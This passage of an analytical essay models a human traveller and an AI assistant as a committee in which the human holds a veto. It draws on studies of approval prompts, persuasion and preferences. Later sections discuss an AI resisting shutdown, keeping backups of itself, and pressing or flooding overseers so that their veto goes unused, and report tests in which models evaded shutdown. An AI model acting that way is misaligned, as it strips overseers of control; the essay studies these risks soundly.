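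Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of the ones they hadn't requested. The rate varied by action, with 88% letting the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, 35% letting it add $12 of travel insurance, and 21% letting it announce publicly that they were travelling. An approval isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone may be glad of the insurance. Yan therefore also compared the outcomes with preferences that participants had stated beforehand, and the two matched about 75% of the time.

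That figure is some evidence of a stable ranking, though not a perfectly stable one. The mismatches could come from careless clicking, a change of mind, or details that participants hadn't considered when they first answered.

Another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that was asked to approve every action, though the comparison isn't fully randomized because Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later. Still, the preference for "ask" is a problem for the idea that the traveller could protect herself by committing to a threshold, since most of these participants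 didn't want to decide beforehand.

### Managers and judges who overrule an algorithm

In older field studies, people overruled machines often enough for researchers to measure the results. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) covers 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Managers could hire against the test's recommendation. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who appeared to do this more often made worse hires on average.

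*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail decisions, found more variation among judges. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less to highly salient events.

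These results concern accuracy, which the committee model doesn't require. A manager who always prefers friendly applicants has a stable ranking, even though the people she chooses may soon leave. Similarly, a judge's overrides that look random as predictions of misconduct might follow some other concern. So the studies show that human overrides often make decisions worse by the algorithm's measure, but not that the humans lack consistent preferences. The officials also had more power than the traveller, who can only keep what she has. A judge who rejects a recommendation to release someone can order detention.

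### Can the AI talk her round?

An assistant that explains its proposals may make the veto less selective. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and most also saw a written explanation. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

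People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they see whether its advice was right. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of being wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the chatbot that had always been wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, and a chatbot's record made no reliable difference to how often it persuaded them.

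A traveller gets only part of this feedback, because going to the city shows her what it is like but not whether she would have enjoyed the coast more. If the trip is pleasant enough, she may never discover that the assistant's advice was poor.

An AI that tries to persuade has a larger effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader. Elite competitive debaters moved people by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. In the fourth, people could donate part of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

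The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and participants were poor at telling which were accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

The effect on attitudes mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But this gives little protection to someone with a veto, because an approval takes effect at once. If the assistant talks the traveller into giving up A+ for the city and she returns to her old ranking a week later, she can't get A+ back without the assistant's cooperation.

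None of these persuasion experiments involved approving an agent's actions, and the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' work was instructed to persuade. An assistant that merely describes its proposals may have less influence. Designers can also limit what the person with the veto reads. Anthropic does this for its automated check, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's commentary, so that the commentary can't lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the commentary and the results of earlier actions, the check got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A traveller might similarly read the price, dates and cancellation terms before the assistant's case for the trip.

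### When a refusal means "I can't decide"

So far, a refusal has meant that the traveller ranks the proposal below her current booking. She might instead refuse because she cannot compare the two. The assistant receives the same answer in both cases.

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Nielsen and Rigotti tested whether people have gaps in their preferences by asking them to rank gambles and letting them leave pairs unranked. About 40% of participants left a pair unranked at least once, though not often. When the researchers made them choose, their answers became less consistent. The gaps were about as common when participants knew the probabilities as when they didn't, which suggests that the gaps came mainly from uncertainty about their tastes rather than about the odds.

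In an experiment by Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), *Choice, Deferral, and Consistency*, one group had to choose an item from each set of real goods, while the other could pay a small cost to put off the decision. When the second group did choose, its choices were more consistent overall. Forced answers therefore seem to mix real preferences with guesses, including answers to permission requests that offer only "yes" and "no".

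The many "ask" rules in Yan's study may reflect the same kind of gap, but someone with complete preferences could also choose "ask" because she wants to know the price first. Sweetening the offer can rule out indifference, but if the traveller holds the coast and refuses the city even with a small discount, she either prefers the coast by more than the discount or can't compare the two. A third button, "I can't decide", would help to distinguish those explanations.

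The assistant should stop proposing the city if she prefers the coast, but if she is undecided, more information about the city might help her. Her indecision still fits the committee model if she keeps what she has, but not if she clicks at random.

### Which pairs fit the model

Suppose the pair holds A+ and the assistant proposes the city, which the traveller likes less. If she approves almost everything, the pair moves to the city. The pair then acts as the assistant would alone, so an observer can predict its choices from the assistant's utilities without knowing hers. The developers who switch off permission checks are in this position for the actions those checks covered, and Anthropic's testers came close to it.

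If she usually refuses but sometimes slips, her answers add noise, and the noise favours the assistant. Let *c* be the probability that she refuses an unwelcome swap. If her mistakes are independent and the assistant keeps asking, the probability that the pair still holds A+ after *n* proposals is

$$c^n.$$

Yan's participants refused unrequested actions about 60% of the time when they had to approve everything. With *c* at 60%, the pair has only an 8% chance of keeping A+ through five proposals. Even with *c* at 99%, the chance falls to about 60% after fifty proposals. One mistaken approval is enough to lose A+, because the assistant won't propose going back. A mistaken refusal does much less harm. If she turns down the better room by accident, the assistant can propose it again, because it prefers that room too. The argument that the pair can't be money-pumped no longer applies, because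 it assumes that she refuses every loss. A limit on repeated proposals would help, as would a right to undo a booking without the assistant's consent.

The committee model fits when the human refuses consistently and understands what she is refusing. Some developers describe firm limits of this kind. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it full administrative control of a computer. But late in a long session, people may approve things they said they would never approve. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 21% said they often let an agent read secret or sensitive files without close review.

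The same person can fit the model for one kind of request and not for another. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual permission requests, so the committee model probably describes how a developer and an agent settle on a plan better than how they carry it out. Similarly, it may describe the travel pair's choice between the coast and the city well, but not the twenty small confirmations that follow.

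## What can be predicted about the pair without a utility function?

A traveller who refuses every loss and an assistant with its own ranking don't maximize one utility function between them, but an observer can still predict a good deal from the veto alone. Suppose that both members' utilities stay fixed, that both know what each proposal will bring, and that a refusal leaves the status quo in place. If they follow the myopic veto rule, the pair's behaviour has these features:

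- No cycles: the pair never pays its way back to a booking it gave up.
- No known losses: it takes no step that either member thinks is a loss, so both end up at least as well off as they started.
- Inertia: it keeps its booking whenever it has a preferential gap.
- Insensitivity to small improvements: a pair that holds the city refuses the coast with or without the better room.
- Dependence on starting point and order: from O, it can end up in the city or at the coast, depending on what the assistant proposes first.

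Some of these predictions still hold when an assumption fails. If the traveller's tastes change from day to day, the pair can pay to end up where it started, but it still never takes a step that either member considers a loss at the time. Inertia holds only if the members judge each change separately, because a package of swaps, or a contract like the one in *Why Not Subagents?*, can lead the pair to accept changes that one member would otherwise reject. The order of offers makes no difference if the software shows the traveller every trip at once.

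Whether an improvement is small depends on how much the objecting member values it. The assistant gets 3 from the city and 2 from the better room at the coast, so it won't propose leaving the city until something makes the coast worth at least 1 more to it. A hotel spa that only the traveller cares about will never make the pair switch to the coast, however much she values it.

### How far the veto narrows the options

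Suppose a website lists 100 trips and the assistant can propose any of them directly. It keeps proposing until the pair reaches an unbeaten trip, meaning one with no alternative that both members prefer. If the two rankings are strict and independent of each other, we can calculate how many unbeaten trips to expect.

The traveller's favourite is always unbeaten. Her second favourite is unbeaten only if the assistant ranks it above her favourite, which has a probability of one half. In general, her *k*th favourite is unbeaten only if the assistant ranks it above all the trips she likes better, which has a probability of 1/*k*. The expected number is therefore

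$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 5.2.$$

An observer who knows both rankings, but not the order of the proposals, can rule out about 95 of the 100 trips. If the pair had a single utility function, the observer could rule out all but one. The more similar the members' tastes are, the more trips the observer can rule out. If the assistant's ranking were the exact reverse of the traveller's, the two would never both prefer another trip, so the observer could rule out none of the 100, and the pair would keep whichever one it booked first.

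### One utility function or two vetoes?

An observer who doesn't know how a system works inside can use its choices to tell the two models apart.

| Observation | One fixed utility function | Two vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses B when it holds A+, and A+ when it holds B | only if the two are tied | yes |
| Still refuses after a small improvement to the alternative | not if they were tied | yes |
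| Ends with a different trip when the same offers come in a different order | only between tied trips | yes |
| Pays to return to a booking it gave up | no | no |
| Accepts a change that one member ranks lower | possible | no |

The committee model and the utility-function model both predict that the pair will avoid cycles, so avoiding cycles doesn't help to distinguish them. The useful evidence is that the pair refuses to switch from A to B or from B to A, and still refuses both switches when one of the options is slightly improved.

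Even that evidence could instead reflect the nuisance of changing a booking. A single maximizer would make exactly the same choices as the pair if it got 0 from A, 0.75 from B and 1.5 from A+, and lost 1 whenever it changed a booking. It would swap A for A+, because it would gain 1.5 and lose only 1. It wouldn't swap A for B or B for A+, because each swap would gain only 0.75, and it wouldn't make either swap in reverse.

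To rule this out, the observer can offer something tiny that both members want, such as a free breakfast at the coastal hotel. The pair accepts it, whereas a maximizer that loses 1 from every change refuses it. Changing cities may be more trouble than adding breakfast, so the observer should also offer to handle all the rebooking.

Refunds also distinguish the pair from a single maximizer. Suppose the traveller values $100 at one unit of utility and the assistant doesn't care about her money. When the pair holds A, a $100 refund is enough for her to accept the city. When the pair holds B, no refund will move it back to the coast, because the assistant would still lose. A single maximizer willing to trade money against the choice of trip would leave the city for a large enough refund, even if it found rebooking very tedious.

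### What spending shows about couples

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, ran a similar test on households. They used Canadian spending surveys to find out whether couples spend money as one person would.

The condition for one person, called Slutsky symmetry, concerns how the price of one good affects purchases of another. Suppose the price of coffee rises slightly, and the household also receives just enough money to stay as well off as before. It may now buy more tea. If the household maximizes one utility function, an equally small rise in the price of tea, again with compensation, must change its coffee purchases by the same amount. This is because both effects are second derivatives of one function, the lowest cost of reaching a given level of utility, and the order of differentiation doesn't matter.

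In a couple, a price change can also change how much influence each partner has. Suppose that, with each partner's influence fixed, a $1 rise in the price of coffee or tea would lead the couple to buy two more units of the other drink. If a $1 rise in the price of coffee also gives the tea drinker more influence, the couple might buy three more units of tea. A $1 rise in the price of tea might still lead them to buy only two more units of coffee, so symmetry fails.

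An efficient couple, meaning one that leaves no way to make one partner better off without harming the other, must meet a weaker condition. Its spending may depart from symmetry, but only through one number, the balance of influence between the two partners. Any price change that shifts this balance must therefore shift spending across all the goods in the same proportions. In matrix form, the couple's price effects are

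$$S = \Sigma + u v^{\top},$$

where Σ is symmetric, *v* lists how much each price shifts the balance, and *u* lists how purchases of each good respond to the shift. The test needs at least five goods, because with fewer any departure from symmetry would fit.

| Condition | One-person households | Two-person households |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | not rejected | rejected |
| Spending depends on total income, not on who receives it | | rejected |
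| The weaker condition for an efficient couple | | not rejected |

This result is more convincing because single people did not fail the symmetry test. If couples had failed only because the economists had a poor model of demand, single people probably would have failed too. The result for the weaker condition is less impressive, since a weaker condition is easier to meet and failing to reject it doesn't prove it true. Browning and Chiappori call their model of couples plausible and a practical next step.

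The parallel with the travel pair is limited because a veto alone doesn't make the pair efficient. Under the myopic veto rule, the pair stays at A even when it could reach A+ through B, which an efficient couple would never do. Real households aren't always efficient either. In rural Burkina Faso, Christopher Udry found that households used land less intensively when a woman farmed the plot, other things being equal, which suggests that some families could have grown more by moving labour or fertilizer between plots.

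The income test is easier to carry over. Economists change who receives the money while keeping the total the same, and a designer could similarly change who makes the proposals without changing the available trips. A single maximizer would book the same trip either way, but the travel pair goes from O to the city if the assistant proposes and to A+ if the traveller does.

### From coherence to resources and shutdown

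Most writers on AI risk care less about which trip a system books than about whether it will gather resources or resist being switched off. Steve Omohundro gave an early argument that it will in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) quotes Omohundro's opening example, a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off, breaks into other machines to copy itself, and takes resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot does these things because they help it win at chess, though nobody programmed it to do them.

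The argument has two steps. The first is the coherence argument, that a capable system will act as an expected utility maximizer. The second is that, for almost any goal, a maximizer does better if it has more resources and keeps running. Omohundro concluded that tendencies to acquire resources and keep running will appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

Later work made the second step more precise. Suppose an agent can either let itself be shut down, which leads to one outcome, or carry on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it has a three in four chance of preferring to carry on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind in 2021. It covers environments with certain symmetries and applies to most goals, but not all. *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives*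 extends the result from utility functions to preference orderings that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow thinks the effect is weaker than people suppose. Clark reports Gallow's finding that randomly chosen desires make an agent somewhat more likely to protect its current desires and keep its options open, but no more likely to favour its own survival. Thorstad adds that an agent may have several goals, and staying switched on might help with one but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. We therefore can't predict what the agent will do without knowing how it weighs its goals.

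#### Does coherence imply goals?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that we can't infer what an agent wants from its coherence alone. For any behaviour, there is a utility function that fits it, even if the behaviour is a robot doing nothing but twitching. Nobody can exploit this robot, yet it has no use for money or power.

Shah also considers a world without chance, in which an AI can foresee everything. There the axioms require little more than a transitive ranking. Transitivity alone can't make an AI dangerous, so if an AI could still be dangerous in that world, the danger must come from what it ranks highly.

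AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* replies that whether behaviour is coherent depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs, not on whether an observer can make it look coherent. An agent that wants apples but keeps trading them away for nothing has a reason to change, even if someone can invent a utility function that the trades maximise. AI Impacts concludes that systems that are already slightly goal-directed face some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goals.

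Both sides can be right, because coherence doesn't create goals about the world but can help an agent pursue such goals more consistently if it already has them. Training often supplies these goals, because developers commonly reward systems for results. The travel example also assumes them, since both members care about which trip they get. Shah's objection therefore gives no reason to expect the pair to be harmless.

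The other main reply is to reject the first step. Adam Bales, like Elliott Thornley, has argued that an agent can avoid exploitation without maximizing expected utility. The pair under the myopic veto rule is one example of such an agent. *There are no coherence theorems* adds that Cox's theorem, which people sometimes cite for the first step, doesn't support that step because it concerns only degrees of belief.

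#### Caring about actions as well as results

Even an expected utility maximizer needn't grab resources if its utility depends on how it gets its results. For example, a trading program might copy the trades of a ruthless profit-maximizer whenever they are legal and otherwise make no trade. This program won't break the law to make money, and it can still have a consistent utility function, defined over its actions as well as its profits.

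Thorstad makes a related point about shutdown using his dog. The dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found than not eat it, but drops it when he asks. Its preference depends on whether he has asked. An AI could likewise prefer to keep working in general but prefer to stop once someone has told it to.

Such preferences are hard to train because results are easier to reward than conduct. A trading firm learns its profit every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. MONA, a training method, is meant to address this by rewarding an agent for the immediate result of each action and an overseer's rating of that action, instead of for everything that follows. This works only as well as the overseer can judge the actions. It is also uncertain whether such restraint would last if AI systems began to design their successors.

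The travel pair gets some of the same benefit without special training. Even if the assistant cares only about results, it can't book a trip using a method the traveller objects to, as long as the method is described in the booking request she sees.

### What the pair would pursue

Clark's argument about resources assumes complete preferences, and he says explicitly that it doesn't cover an agent with incomplete ones. The pair is such an agent, but the assistant has its own complete ranking, so it may have a reason to seek things that the pair as a whole has no reason to seek.

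Here are four things the pair might do, with the change in each member's utility compared with the status quo:

| Change | Human | AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim a free voucher that pays for a better room on any trip | +1 | +1 | goes ahead |
| Buy the assistant more computing power with her money | −1 | +1 | the traveller refuses |
| Keep a backup of the assistant at no cost to her | 0 | +1 | goes ahead |
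| Switch the assistant off for good | +1 | −1 | the assistant doesn't propose it |

The pair pursues the voucher because more money for travel serves both members. The traveller can refuse the computing power, which serves only the assistant. But under the myopic veto rule she refuses only what leaves her worse off, so the rule doesn't stop the backup. An assistant could collect many things this way if she didn't expect to miss any of them. The veto also doesn't protect anyone outside the pair. If a voucher is the last one available, the traveller and the assistant can agree to take it from another customer.

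#### When a bigger budget is bad for the traveller

A single maximizer never loses by gaining an option, since it can ignore the option. This is one reason to expect such agents to seek money and power. But a committee member can lose, because another member may use the new option.

Suppose the traveller has nothing booked, and the city costs more than the coast. If the assistant makes the only proposal, the result depends on how much the pair can spend:

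| Budget | Affordable trips | AI proposes | Human gets | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | A, A+ | A+ | 3 | 2 |
| $1,500 | A, A+, B | B | 1 | 3 |

The traveller does better with the smaller budget, even if the extra $500 is a gift. If she looks ahead, she will turn it down, or accept it only for use at the coast. If she doesn't, she will probably take the money, because it seems harmless until the assistant proposes the city. So we can't assume the pair will seek more resources just because each member would like them if choosing alone.

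#### The off switch

The last row of the earlier table points to a problem with shutdown. If switching the assistant off required both members' consent, like any other change, the assistant could block it for ever by never agreeing. The traveller therefore needs an off switch that she can use alone. Alternatively, the designer could make "off" the status quo, so that the pair's inertia favours shutdown and the assistant stops at the end of each session unless both members agree to start another.

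Neither arrangement removes the assistant's reason to influence her. Clark argues that for an agent with a settled goal, the chance of a human override is a cost whatever the goal is. If the assistant proposes the city from O and she refuses with probability *r*, it expects a utility of

$$3(1-r).$$

Making the human 10 percentage points less likely to refuse is worth 0.3 to the AI. It could do this without breaking the veto, by making the city sound better or by sending so many requests that she stops reading them. Clark worries that people could formally keep their authority but never effectively use it.

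Clark thinks caring about people's welfare doesn't fully solve the problem, because the people who hold the veto are usually only some of those the AI serves. Suppose an assistant serves a million customers and values their welfare equally, and ten of them are managers who can overrule it. Even if its handling of those ten destroyed all their welfare, the total would fall by only about 0.001%. A slightly better service for everyone else could outweigh that. If the assistant served only our traveller, the same harm would fall on everyone it cared about, so it would have much less reason to inflict it.

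This calculation assumes that the AI adds up welfare, that managing the overseers harms nobody else, and that the AI sees no value in being corrected. The last assumption matters most. An AI that thinks it may have misunderstood its task has a reason to keep the veto working, as in the off-switch game. Clark also acknowledges that an AI may not act on an incentive, because it may have no way to do so that is worth the trouble.

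Thorstad reviews a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared, so much of it may have come from models trying to finish the task they had been given. The cause may matter less to a designer than the fact that an off switch sometimes failed when the instructions were unclear.

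### Would the pair act differently if its actions had different effects?

Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a test for agency that doesn't depend on complete preferences. A system is an agent if changing how its actions affect the world would change how it acts. A motion-sensitive light switch, which Chai and Railton mention as something with hardly any agency, fails this test. If an electrician connected it to a siren instead of a lamp, it would respond to movement exactly as before.

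The travel pair passes this test for at least some changes. Suppose it holds A, and the button marked "city" books the city. The traveller refuses to let the assistant press it. The travel company then changes the system so that the button books the better room at the coast, and both members know this. They agree to press it. The pair's choice changed because the action's effect changed, and we didn't need to know how the pair ranks the coast against the city.

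Other changes make no difference. If the pair holds B and the "coast" button switches from booking A to booking A+, the assistant declines to press it either way. That alone doesn't rule out treating the pair as a single maximizer, since a maximizer that liked the city best would also ignore the change.

We can use the same test to find out which member is making the decision, by keeping the effect on the assistant the same and varying the effect on the traveller. If she accepts good trips and refuses bad ones, her veto affects the pair's choices. If she approves everything, as many of Anthropic's testers did when they received a dangerous command, the pair's choices depend only on the assistant's preferences.

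The pair's goal is harder to identify. Clark explains that formal measures of goal-directedness compare a system's behaviour with what it would do if it maximized a candidate utility function. If the assistant can propose any trip, the pair ends in the city when it starts from O or B, and at A+ when it starts from A or A+. A utility function that ranks the city first predicts two of these four results, as does one that ranks A+ first, and no fixed ranking of the trips predicts more than two. The rule that the assistant picks its favourite among the trips the traveller will accept predicts all four, but applying it requires both members' utilities.

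### What the pair believes

Christian List and Philip Pettit's theory of group agents starts from judgments instead of choices. They argue that a group can be an agent if it forms its own beliefs and goals and acts on them reasonably consistently. But voting on each question separately can produce contradictions, even if every member is consistent. Requiring unanimity avoids these contradictions but leaves some questions open.

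Suppose the traveller and the assistant are considering a trip to the mountains. Both think it is worth making only if there is snow and the road is open.

| | Will there be snow? | Will the road be open? | Should they go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | yes | no | no |
| Assistant | no | yes | no |
| The pair, by unanimity | no view | no view | no |

The pair's judgments can't contradict each other, because the traveller shares all of them and her own judgments are consistent. For the same reason, both members already accept anything the pair's judgments imply. But the pair has no view about the snow or the road, so it has a conclusion without an agreed reason for it.

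If the app has to answer every question, its answers can depend on the order in which it takes them. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002) describes a group that considers connected questions one at a time and lets earlier answers constrain later ones. Suppose the app records "yes" whenever the two disagree. If it starts with the snow and the road, it records "yes" to both and must then record that they should go, although the two agree that they shouldn't. If it starts with the trip, it records "no", then "yes" to snow, and must then record that the road will be closed.

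Strict unanimity doesn't have this problem, because the pair accepts the same judgments whatever order the questions come in. The pair's bookings still depend on the order of the offers, because it can leave a question about snow unanswered but always has some booking, even if that booking is no trip.

The gaps in the pair's beliefs also help predict how it will respond to news. If the traveller learns that the road is open, she will want to go to the mountains, but the pair will stay at home because the assistant still expects no snow. A reliable snow forecast would likewise persuade only the assistant. The pair will go only if it gets both pieces of news.

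Unanimity about decisions is also different from unanimity about joining together. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) studies when several agents inside a neural network could combine so that each does better than it would alone. It represents each agent by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes. With only two outcomes, such a combination is impossible, because making one outcome more likely makes the other less likely. With three or more, it can be possible, but only if the combination is a weighted product of the agents' probabilities, since simple averaging never works. Joining together is easier for the travel pair, because neither member can book anything without the other and both prefer any of the three trips to staying at home.
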